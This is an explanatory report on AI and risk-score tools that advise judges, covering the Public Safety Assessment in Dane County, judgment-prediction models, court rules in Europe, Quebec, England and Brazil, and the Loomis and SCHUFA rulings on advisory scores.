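# AI as Decision Support for Judges: Final Authority, Anonymised Court Data and the Limits of Advisory Predictions

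## What do the tools predict, and what makes a prediction advisory?

Judicial decision-support tools are computer programs that give a judge a number, a forecast, earlier cases or draft text to use in deciding a case. Many American courts have long used risk scores at bail hearings. Researchers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Japan train models to predict rulings, and courts have begun to try assistants built on language models. The builders usually call these tools advisory, meaning that the judge may consider, adapt or reject the output, which has no legal effect of its own. The judge keeps final authority, which is the legal power and duty to decide the case and answer for the reasons.

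In the late 2010s, a judicial officer known as a commissioner handled bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, seeing 20 to 40 people on an ordinary afternoon for three to seven minutes each. Suppose one of them is 22 and that police have arrested him for a non-violent offence while an earlier charge is pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year. The commissioner rereads the charges and the police affidavit. A printout gives the man's risk of missing court as 4 out of 6 and his risk of a new arrest as 5 out of 6. It shows no flag for violence and recommends cash bail. The prosecutor and the public defender, who got their copies a few minutes ago, each speak briefly. The commissioner then chooses between a cash bond, which keeps the man in jail until he pays, and a signature bond, which releases him on a promise to pay if he fails to appear.

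The man is invented, but the setting is real. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, based on visits they made while running a randomised trial of the score. The recommendation did not bind the commissioner.

### Nine factors and a formula

The two scores and the flag come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to build it in a project that ended in 2013. They used roughly 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that dozens of US jurisdictions now give the results to judges.

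"Artificial intelligence" is a generous name for it. Most risk instruments now in use rest on older actuarial statistics, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found when they reviewed the research on such tools. The PSA's weights seem to come from a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Nothing in it learns from new cases. A clerk could do the sum on paper, although APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit that in order to avoid slips. (APPR is Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that publishes the scoring rules and guides courts in using them.)

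The inputs are nine facts about the person's age, current charge and criminal history. Race and gender play no part, and nobody has to interview the defendant. Each fact adds points to one or more of three totals, on the scale that APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out:

| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
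| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
| Prior felony conviction | (see row above) | 1 | (see row above) |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
| Missed court in past two years | 2, or 4 for twice or more | 1, or 2 for twice or more | – |
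| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The program then converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6. For new arrests, 5 or 6 points give a score of 4, 7 or 8 points give a 5, and 9 to 13 points (the maximum) give a 6. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag, which is set to yes at 4 points or more. The man in the example has 4 points for missing court (1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction, 2 for last year's absence), which convert to a score of 4. He has 7 points for a new arrest, including 2 for his age, which convert to a score of 5.

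The scores become a recommendation only in a second step, through a fixed formula called the decision-making framework (DMF). *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that every jurisdiction uses the same scoring rules, but that each jurisdiction's courts, prosecutors and public defenders agree on which recommendation goes with which pair of scores. According to Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Dane County's framework recommended a signature bond if both scores were below 5 and cash bail otherwise. It also recommended cash bail for a serious violent charge, an extradition or a violence flag, whatever the scores were.

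With a new-arrest score of 5, the 22-year-old is recommended for cash bail. If the police had arrested him a few months later, after he turned 23, he would have had 5 points instead of 7, giving him a score of 4 and a recommendation of release on his signature. The cut-off reflects how much risk the county was willing to accept, which is a policy question. Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard most of these cases, seems to have seen it that way. He told Greiner and colleagues that he looked first at the missed-court score and the record behind it, then at pending cases, then at the new-arrest score. He gave the framework less attention because he doubted that it was evidence-based and suspected that it came from a debate about community standards.

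Guidance has since moved away from this design. APPR's *Best Practices in Pretrial Moving to a Release Conditions Matrix* (2021), a set of slides for Dane County, advised replacing the framework with a "release conditions matrix", a grid that matches scores to levels of supervision. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* says that the matrix is not a tool for choosing between release and detention, and that it should contain no financial conditions. A matrix that follows this guidance could not produce the example's recommendation of cash bail.

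### Forecasting people and forecasting courts

Risk scores are one of four kinds of tool that judges may meet.

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Age, charges, criminal history | A number or band for missing court or rearrest | Judges at bail, sentencing and parole; the lawyers often see it too |
| Legal judgment prediction | A text describing the case | The likely ruling, charge or sentence | Mostly researchers; potentially courts, lawyers and litigants |
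| Similar-case or sentencing-range tool | The facts or main features of a case | Earlier judgments like it, or the spread of sentences in them | Judges and clerks who want consistency |
| Generative assistant | A question, a case file or an instruction | A summary, a list of authorities or a draft | Judges and clerks |

Other tools similar to the PSA also belong in the first row. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), for instance, uses eight factors to estimate whether a person will return to court. CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026) announced new reappearance figures for this assessment in March 2026.

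Legal judgment prediction systems vary more in their inputs and outputs. The model in *Japanese Tort-case Dataset for Rationale-supported Legal Judgment Prediction* (Yamada, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2023) takes the undisputed facts and both sides' arguments, then predicts whether the court found a tort and which arguments it accepted. *LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 model and trained on Hong Kong judgments. It starts from a plaintiff's claim and the facts, and reasons step by step towards a ruling for or against the plaintiff. For Chinese criminal cases, *VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) predicts the statute, the charge and the band of prison terms from a narrative of the facts.

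VERDICT also shows that the rows of the table overlap. It is a predictor made of several language-model agents with courtroom titles. A "clerk" extracts the key facts, an "assistant" retrieves statutes, a "case-handling judge" drafts an opinion, a "supervisor" checks the draft against precedents and sends it back if it fails, and a "presiding judge" issues the result. Without this last step, the system would be a search tool and a drafting assistant. In one test case, a man at a barbecue stall had beaten a stranger with a beer bottle because the stranger looked at him. The drafting agent proposed intentional injury. The supervisor rejected that because the man had attacked in public to vent his anger, and the final output matched the charge in the real judgment, "picking quarrels".

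The more important distinction is between predicting a person's conduct and predicting a court's ruling. A risk score predicts an event outside the courtroom, not the bail judge's own decision, and whether that event happened can be checked later. Officials still influence the outcome. In the PSA, a "new criminal arrest" includes a citation or summons and does not establish guilt, and a missed hearing counts only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar.

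Judgment prediction treats the court's decision as the correct answer. Shi and colleagues measure success as "concordance with court decisions", so a model scores higher for reproducing a court's mistake than for avoiding it. A judge who consults such a model learns what courts have tended to do in cases that read like this one. That can be useful for consistency, but it is weak evidence that the ruling would be right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi confined their review to risk scores partly because the legal correctness of an opinion is hard to measure.

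A judge needs more than either kind of forecast to reach a decision. The law requires a bail judge to weigh the risks against the harm of jailing someone who is presumed innocent, and a sentencing judge may care about deterrence or retribution, which a rearrest figure doesn't measure. Judges also observe things that are missing from the tool's data. Some of these are informative, but others, such as a defendant's demeanour, may only add noise.

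### When a flag is wrong

Accuracy figures for these tools can easily mislead. In an invented example, 250 of 1,000 people awaiting trial would be arrested again if released. A tool correctly flags 60% of those 250 as high risk, which is 150 people, and misses the other 100. It also wrongly flags 30% of the remaining 750, which is 225 people. So 225 of its 375 flags, or three in five, are wrong.

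If the judge restricts everyone with a flag and releases everyone else without conditions, the 225 are false positives, people the judge restricts who would have caused no harm. The 100 are false negatives, people the judge releases and the police then arrest. The flag still carries information, because 40% of people with a flag would be rearrested, against 16% of those without one and 25% of the whole group.

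Accuracy, the share of people the tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The tool in the example scores 67.5%, but one that never flagged anyone would score 75%, because three-quarters of the group would stay out of trouble.

A tool is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. If the printout gives flagged people a 40% chance of rearrest and 40% are rearrested, the tool is well calibrated for them, even though most of its flags are wrong. Real figures are similar. In Calaveras County, California, the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* lists 47% of people with the highest new-arrest score as staying free of arrest. Such percentages also need checking locally. Tuolumne County (2024), also in California, uses success rates from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA until it has its own data.

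Researchers most often report a measure called the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who would be rearrested than to a randomly chosen person who would not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The flag in the example yields 0.65, within the range that reviewers have found for real pretrial instruments. The AUC depends only on ranking, so it would not change if the tool halved every probability it printed, even though a judge who relied on those probabilities would be badly misled.

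None of these measures determines the score at which a person is flagged. A lower threshold would catch more of the 250 but wrongly flag more of the 750, and weighing missed cases against wrongful flags is a value judgment. The example also assumes we know what all 1,000 people would do if released. No court knows this, because it cannot observe what the people it keeps in jail would have done. This problem is known as selective labels, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) treats it as the main obstacle to judging the Dane County results.

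### From information to decision

The same output can influence a case much more at one stage of the procedure than at another. A practical test of whether it is advisory is to ask what happens if the judge does nothing with it.

A tool that supplies only information triggers no action, and its score appears alongside the police affidavit. For the score to count as advice at this level, the judge must be able to understand and check it, so APPR requires every report to show all nine factors and keep the three scores separate. This disclosure may not be enough. Nicholas McNamara, a Dane County judge who reviewed bail later in some cases, used the two scales and their underlying records but paid little attention to the violence flag because he did not know how the program calculated it. Judges also need to know the limits of a score. In January 2026, Multnomah County, Oregon, cautioned that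 the PSA describes patterns among groups and gives no actual probability for a single person.

A recommendation goes further, since it names one of the judge's options. The judge must still choose, and for the tool to remain advisory, an override (a decision that departs from the recommendation) should burden the judge no more than agreement does. In Dane County, the commissioner would ask a prosecutor who disagreed with the printout to explain why. If a case was about to end without any mention of the printout, the county employee who had prepared it often spoke up. Nobody had to follow the recommendation, but it became the default that others had to argue against.

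Some instructions push judges harder to follow the tool. Under Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Guide*, the judge sets the least restrictive conditions consistent with the matrix but has discretion to deviate. That is close to a default, an output that takes effect unless the judge acts. Dane County had a true default for supervision, which got less attention than bail. When a commissioner referred someone to the pretrial services office without stating a level of supervision, and the case had a printout, the office applied the level the formula had produced. Greiner and colleagues learned from one commissioner that commissioners rarely if ever stated a level. The same printout was therefore advice about bail but in practice determined supervision. A default can be advisory only if the judge knows it exists, sees what it will do in the case at hand, and can easily override it.

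A draft has no effect until the judge signs it, so it is formally weaker than a default. But it comes with its reasons already written, and reasons are the part of the work the judge has to answer for. To treat a draft as advice, a judge has to test it against the record and be ready to write the opposite. In the beer-bottle case, the first draft had the wrong charge, and another piece of software caught the error. With only a drafting assistant, the judge would have to catch such errors.

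In the most extreme case, the output takes effect without any act by a judge, so it is no longer advisory, even if the manual describes it that way.

The manuals and papers often say that their tools are not meant to replace judges. APPR's *How the PSA Works* says that the PSA "does not replace judicial discretion". Liao and colleagues call VERDICT an assistant and write that "human judges must remain the final safeguard", although they also describe its presiding agent as "the ultimate decision-maker". The abstract of LegalReasoner says that judgment prediction "aims to function as a judge", but its ethics statement presents the system as a research tool, "not as a replacement for human judicial decision-making". Yamada and colleagues say that they "did not intend to replace judges or courts". They explain that judges recognise new rights and revise old readings of the law as times change,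 and that their prediction task covers neither.

These statements may well be sincere, but they describe only what the authors intend. All three papers test their models against past judgments, and none observes a judge using the output, so they provide no evidence of how judges use it. The authors also cannot control what others do with work they release, and Shi and colleagues have put their training data online. Shi and colleagues say they do not advocate deploying such systems directly in courts, but a year later Liao and colleagues open their paper by saying that courts with heavy caseloads increasingly use the same kind of system.

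## What do laws and court rules say about who decides?

Legislatures and courts decide how judges may use an AI tool, even if its builder calls it advisory. They have issued many sets of rules since 2022, and the drafters agree on the main point: a human judge decides the case and is responsible for the decision. They disagree about what software may do before the judge decides, especially whether it may give the judge a prediction of the outcome.

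Most of these rules are advice. *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), addresses judges and court administrations in the Council's member states. UNESCO released guidelines for courts worldwide in the same month, December 2025. Judges in England and Wales have the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), and the same body added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in October 2026. Quebec's courts, from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal, adopted joint guidelines on 4 September 2026. The Cour supérieure du Québec's announcement, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), calls them recommendations.

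China's Supreme People's Court issued its opinions on judicial AI in December 2022 as policy for the courts below it. The Brazilian and European Union rules have more force. Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, from March 2025, binds the courts the council supervises, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 is legislation.

| Rules | What AI may do | Predicting or recommending an outcome |
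|---|---|---|
| China (2022) | Find similar cases, help to draft, assist throughout a case | Allowed, as a reference only |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Assist judges, on conditions | Allowed as high-risk assistance; some crime prediction banned |
| Brazil (2025) | Depends on the risk class of the task | Legal conclusions are high-risk; predicting reoffending from personal traits is banned |
| England and Wales (2025–26) | Summaries, chronologies, transcription, office work | AI may not determine outcomes |
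| CEPEJ (2025) | Office work first, research and drafting later | Never binding; drafts possible in routine cases |
| UNESCO (2025) | Support under human oversight | Commentators differ |
| Quebec (2026) | Strictly descriptive summaries | Not allowed |

### Responsibility, and the freedom to disagree

In England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name, and they must read the underlying documents even when they have a summary. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the judiciary's 2026 statement on AI shortly before becoming Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. Its central requirement, quoted in Rose (2026), *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, is that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. AI may not determine the result or displace the judge's reasoning,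 assessment of evidence or discretion, according to *England*, a report in Scottish Legal News. Whitehead (2026), in *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules*, reported on 4 December that Morocco's Supreme Council of the Judiciary also lets AI assist with research and preparation but never replace a judge.

Judges with this kind of final authority can still face considerable pressure to agree with the machine. A judge who must write a paragraph to explain each override, but need not explain agreement, will tend to agree when busy. CEPEJ's guidelines address this problem most directly. Under them, an AI output never binds, no judge has to use it, and no judge has to give specific reasons for departing from it. Judges may also opt out of receiving suggestions at all. Developers should not make systems as persuasive as possible, because persuasive systems encourage automation bias.

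Requiring judges to give written reasons for overriding a tool would make its output the starting point that they have to argue against, although those reasons would also show where the tool fails and where a judge is being arbitrary. Judges already owe the parties reasons for the decision itself, and those can be checked on appeal.

One paragraph of the CEPEJ guidelines is in tension with the rest. It advises that judges should not have to do anything to switch the system on, and that procedural law should fix in advance when courts use it. A system that runs automatically and lets judges opt out would satisfy both this paragraph and the right to refuse, but it would make using the system the default. Dane County's experience with supervision levels suggests that people can leave a default in place without really deciding to.

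The Chinese opinions grant similar freedoms. AI output can serve only as a reference, responsibility stays with the judge, and users may decline the help or leave the system at any time. But the Supreme People's Court also encourages courts to develop software that warns when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases, and lists it among the tools for managing courts. A judge who expects managers to see such a warning has a reason to stay close to those earlier judgments, which could weaken the freedom to reject the AI's advice.

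### Which tasks may a court hand over?

CEPEJ recommends that a court start from a problem, such as a backlog of repetitive claims, and turn to generative AI only if ordinary software can't solve it. After training staff and setting up oversight, the court first uses AI for work that does not affect the decision, such as extracting names, dates and amounts from documents. In a second phase, it adds hearing minutes, routine orders and checks of whether an appeal meets the formal requirements. The court may move to a third phase, in which the system suggests case law for a particular dispute, only if the earlier phases went well and it has a plan for reversing the move. At the end of the third phase, the system may propose drafts that incorporate the relevant precedents, but only in highly standardised procedures.

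The proposed tests cover modest cases such as payment orders, small claims and standard administrative fines, where all the evidence is on paper. Novel points of law, recent legislation and constitutional questions stay with the judge, as do cases about children, fundamental rights or detention, where CEPEJ limits generative AI to technical support. But CEPEJ isn't entirely consistent on detention. It later asks for readable explanations of "AI-generated recommendations affecting liberty", which presupposes that such recommendations are made.

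The 22-year-old in Dane County would get little from these protections even if his hearing took place in Europe, because they cover generative AI and the Public Safety Assessment is a points table. Quebec's guidelines have the same limit. Rules written with chatbots in mind can therefore strictly regulate a summary of the police affidavit without covering the score attached to it.

England and Wales instead sort tasks by whether the judge can check the result. AI is potentially useful for summaries, emails, presentations and meeting notes. The 2025 guidance does not recommend it for legal research, because chatbots are a poor way to find information that the user cannot verify. Nor does it recommend AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". The judiciary has since run pilots on chronologies, redaction, transcription and document analysis.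 Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled.

Morocco permits research with AI, England advises against it, and CEPEJ puts it in a late phase. These positions differ partly because they concern different software. The English advice covers public chatbots, which do not draw on an authoritative database, while CEPEJ means custom systems that are connected to official case law and automatically check every citation. Such systems are not yet common. When CEPEJ surveyed its network in October 2025, 33 of 43 member states replied, and 46% of those said their courts use generative AI. Of that group, 74% mentioned off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT and 52% mentioned tailored ones (countries could name both). CEPEJ also wants courts to use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Taken literally,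 that would exclude every large language model now on sale, because nobody can yet fully explain how a network of that size reaches a decision.

Quebec has set the strictest limits. Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) reports that judges may not use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, weighing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome, or drafting any part of the reasons. They may use it for a strictly descriptive summary of who said what and in what order, if every item can be checked against the source. They may not enter their own notes on a pending file. They also may not enter the parties' documents unless someone has verified the contents, because a document can contain hidden instructions that skew the output. If it is unclear whether a use is allowed, the judge should abstain.

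The courts had reason to be cautious, since none of them had an authorised, secure tool and the newspaper La Presse had reported some months earlier on a Quebec judgment that referred to non-existent case law. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who works on legal design, accepts the ban on delegating decisions to AI but thinks the permission to use it for summaries is unworkable. He told Canadian Lawyer that AI is good at pointing out inconsistencies, which a summary can't do if it makes no judgment about what matters. He also asks what a judge has left to summarise once notes, party documents and confidential material are excluded.

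Shniger has a point about summaries, because shortening a source means deciding what is relevant. Using a tool to reduce 400 pages of testimony to four involves several hundred such decisions. The judge can check each sentence of the summary, but can find what was left out only by reading all 400 pages, which is presumably why the English guidance still requires judges to read the documents.

### What the AI Act requires of judicial tools

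The AI Act regulates systems according to the harm they could do, and its Annex III lists the high-risk uses. The entry for courts, quoted in CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The reasons given in the preamble are that such tools can affect the rule of law and the right to a fair trial, and that they carry risks of bias, error and opacity. Under the preamble, AI may support a judge's decision-making power, provided that the final decision remains a human activity.

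High-risk systems are lawful if the people responsible for them meet certain duties. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A court that deploys the system must first assess its effect on fundamental rights. Article 14 then deals with human oversight, mainly as a matter of design. The provider has to build the system so that the person overseeing it can:

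- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- interrupt the system.

These laws and rules let judges override the advice, but they don't ensure that judges ever do. Experiments are needed to show whether oversight catches bad advice in practice. Dane County's default for supervision would probably pass this part of the test, even though commissioners hardly ever departed from it.

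Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the high-risk class because they pose no significant risk, including by not materially influencing a decision. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decision without replacing or influencing the human assessment in the absence of proper human review, or only does preparatory work for an assessment. Indexing a case file or translating an exhibit is plainly preparatory.

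A search for similar cases is harder to classify. It helps prepare a ruling, but Annex III expressly covers research into the law. A tool that returns every judgment citing a given section seems preparatory, whereas ranking precedents by how well they fit the claimant's argument involves some interpretation. The provider makes the first assessment and must document it. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the classification, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes. A system that profiles individuals cannot use the exemption even if its role is preparatory, so a European risk score that counts as AI could not be excluded under this exemption.

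Article 5 goes further and bans marketing or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the system relies solely on profiling the person or assessing personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. CEPEJ describes the ban too broadly as a prohibition of crime prediction systems.

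The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". A score derived from a personality questionnaire and a home address would be banned. There is a better argument that the ban doesn't cover a bail score that counts convictions and a pending charge, although the convictions are for past crimes and the score predicts a new one. A points table such as the PSA may not be an AI system at all, since both the Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI define such a system as one that infers how to produce its output, and the PSA only adds up points.

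The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Until then, courts can install a judicial tool that doesn't yet meet the requirements in Article 14.

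### Is a predicted outcome still advice?

The AI Act treats software that predicts rulings as a risky form of assistance that courts may use under conditions. Bulgaria has gone ahead with such a tool. CEPEJ describes a model, trained on anonymised decisions selected by judges, that analyses cases, drafts judicial acts and is meant to detect divergent practice. Its stated purpose is to make justice more predictable and consistent. It is one of two tools that CEPEJ classes as predicting litigation outcomes, out of 51 added to its register in 2025. Another 33 count as decision support, a category that includes software for calculating sentencing and compensation scales, though a judge may see little difference between a calculated award and a predicted one.

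CEPEJ neither bans nor recommends outcome predictions. Its guidelines omit them from a list of suitable uses, which it calls non-exhaustive, and nobody in its survey reported using generative AI to estimate outcomes in figures. But its final phase allows proposed drafts, and a draft order to pay €900 is a recommendation to order that payment, even if the court doesn't call it one.

Quebec's courts take the opposite view and keep generative AI out of both a judge's reasoning and the result. The Cour du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* describe judging as a fundamentally human function. Predicting a result would require some analysis of the facts, so a prediction would breach the rule even if the judge ignored it.

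Summaries of UNESCO's guidelines differ on how strictly they limit AI in courts. Saad's *UNESCO Just Drew the Red Lines for AI in Courts* says AI stops being an assistant once it predicts or recommends outcomes, suggests how to interpret evidence or proposes a sentence, even if a human signs at the end. Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025) reports that AI can support judicial decision-making, subject to fifteen principles. CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* stresses human judgement and meaningful oversight. Either of these last two descriptions could allow a forecast that a judge is free to reject, so the ban on predictions is safer to cite as Saad's interpretation than as UNESCO's rule.

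The first argument for allowing predictions is consistency. Two people with the same claim should not get different results because they had different judges. An individual judge cannot easily see how courts across a country decide such claims, but a forecast can show the pattern. Judges already hear predictions from lawyers on both sides, who argue that precedent favours them, and nobody thinks this takes the decision away from the judge. The argument is stronger at bail hearings. The law requires the judge to estimate whether the defendant will return to court, so a judge who refuses a statistical estimate must still estimate the risk unaided.

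Another argument for courts providing their own forecasting tools is practical. CEPEJ warns of "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of commercial tools inside the courts. A judge who wants a forecast can get one from a phone in seconds. A court that provides the tool can at least test it, log its use and tell the parties about it.

One objection to advisory predictions is that they influence judges before they have reasoned through the case. Saad argues that a judge's signature proves little if the system has already steered the judge's thinking. A program's prediction seems neutral and nobody can cross-examine it, whereas a lawyer's prediction can be challenged by the opposing side. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes a related reason for keeping AI out of decisions, given by the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia. The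 court says that AI "does not engage in a reasoning process", nor in one specific to the circumstances before it.

England's objection that the analysis is unconvincing and Victoria's that reasoning is absent are both claims about what software can do, and software has improved a great deal. A rule based on these claims should lapse when they stop being true. CEPEJ's reason for constitutional cases does not depend on what software can do. It argues that even if machines became able to weigh the values involved, humans should still decide, because the question concerns how citizens have chosen to govern themselves.

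The English requirement to verify every output is hard to apply to predictions. A judge can check a chronology against the file, but nothing in the file will confirm or refute a program's estimate that a claim has a 70% chance of success. The judge can only work out the right answer independently and see whether the estimate matches. By then the prediction is no longer useful, except perhaps as a reason for the judge to look again.

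Advice is useless if it never changes a decision, so what matters is how it changes one. An overlooked precedent gives the judge a reason that the parties can contest and an appeal court can review. A predicted outcome given only as a percentage influences the judge without adding any reason to the judgment. On this view, a tool that finds similar cases is easier to defend than one that scores outcomes. A draft judgment falls in between, because its reasons can be inspected but come with a result already attached.

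Brazil restricts risk scores more tightly than predicted rulings, even though a bail judge has to forecast conduct anyway. Its resolution prohibits systems that evaluate people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as a basis for judicial decisions, which appears to rule out anything like the PSA's new-arrest scale. The resolution classes software that draws conclusions about how the law applies to a set of facts as high-risk, so courts can still use it under closer supervision. The stricter treatment of risk scores can be read as a judgment about harm, since a wrong forecast of conduct can put someone in jail for what other people with a similar record have done.

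### Must the judge tell the parties?

Parties can contest an AI tool's influence on a ruling only if they know about it. CEPEJ gives them a right to know which parts of a ruling were produced with help from generative AI, and asks courts to document any use of it in decision-making. It also calls for specific remedies against "AI-influenced" determinations. Paraguay's Supreme Court, with UNESCO's support, requires courts to disclose when AI tools influence judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*.

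England and Wales start from the opposite presumption, that judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary sees no reason why AI could not be a useful secondary tool for that work if judges follow its guidance. It also says that lawyers who use AI responsibly do not normally need to mention it. New Zealand's guidelines for lawyers require disclosure only if the court or tribunal asks, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*.

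The English presumption that judges need not disclose their use of AI resembles the treatment of clerks' memos, which judges do not publish. A duty to report every use of software would also soon cover spelling checkers and search engines. But thousands of judges may consult the same model, whereas a clerk works for one judge or one court. An undisclosed flaw in the model could therefore affect otherwise unrelated cases, and the parties to any one of them would have no way to notice it.

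In Brazil, a judge who drafts with generative AI may choose whether to mention it in the decision, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. Auditors can use these records to trace a faulty model through the courts, but the records are less useful to a litigant who is about to appeal. The AI Act will help litigants more, because once its high-risk duties apply, anyone who deploys a listed system to make or assist decisions about people must inform those people that they are subject to it. This notice does not show how much the system contributed, so a litigant who receives it may still have to persuade a higher court that the judge let the software decide.

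## When has a judge handed over the decision?

A higher court has only the judgment, the file and a record of what the judge said in the courtroom to determine whether a tool advised the judge or decided the case. Courts in several countries have faced this problem since 2016, first with risk scores and more recently with text that seems to come from a language model. Some of their tests are much easier to satisfy than others.

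### Considering a score without relying on it

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool whose maker, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. Loomis was rated high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them as a reason for ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to a total of eleven years on the two charges, six of them in confinement.

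Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS score at his sentencing had denied him due process. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective. They may use it to help identify low-risk people for alternatives to prison, or to help set the conditions of probation. A judge who uses it must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

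The court also required a written warning in every background report that includes a COMPAS score. Besides those limits, the warning has to tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs the factors
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
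- the program compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin
- its purpose was to help corrections staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider a COMPAS score, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not rely on it, meaning depend on it.

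That is clear on paper, but neither the warnings nor the reasons show what influenced the judge. A warning proves only that the judge had a chance to read it. The law professor Christopher Slobogin pointed out in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, someone with a high score is much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison. Judges may struggle to follow the court's instructions even if they try.

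Written reasons are weak evidence too, because a judge can come up with them after deciding. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the sentencing judge's statement, made when Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. That may well be true, but people are often wrong about what influenced them, and a judge defending a sentence has an obvious motive to say so.

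Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. So a judge who gives the score great weight is fairly safe from appeal only if the stated reasons leave it out.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to go further and discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time they use it. This would at least show whether the judge understood the score. It would also be difficult, since by her account the supreme court itself had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. (Over her dissent, the court had refused Northpointe's offer of a brief on the subject.)

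### When the score is already the decision

The Wisconsin rule concerns one judge's reasons in one case. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union looked instead at what usually happens once a score exists.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked for the data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Builders of judicial tools similarly say that their tools only inform judges, who make the decisions.

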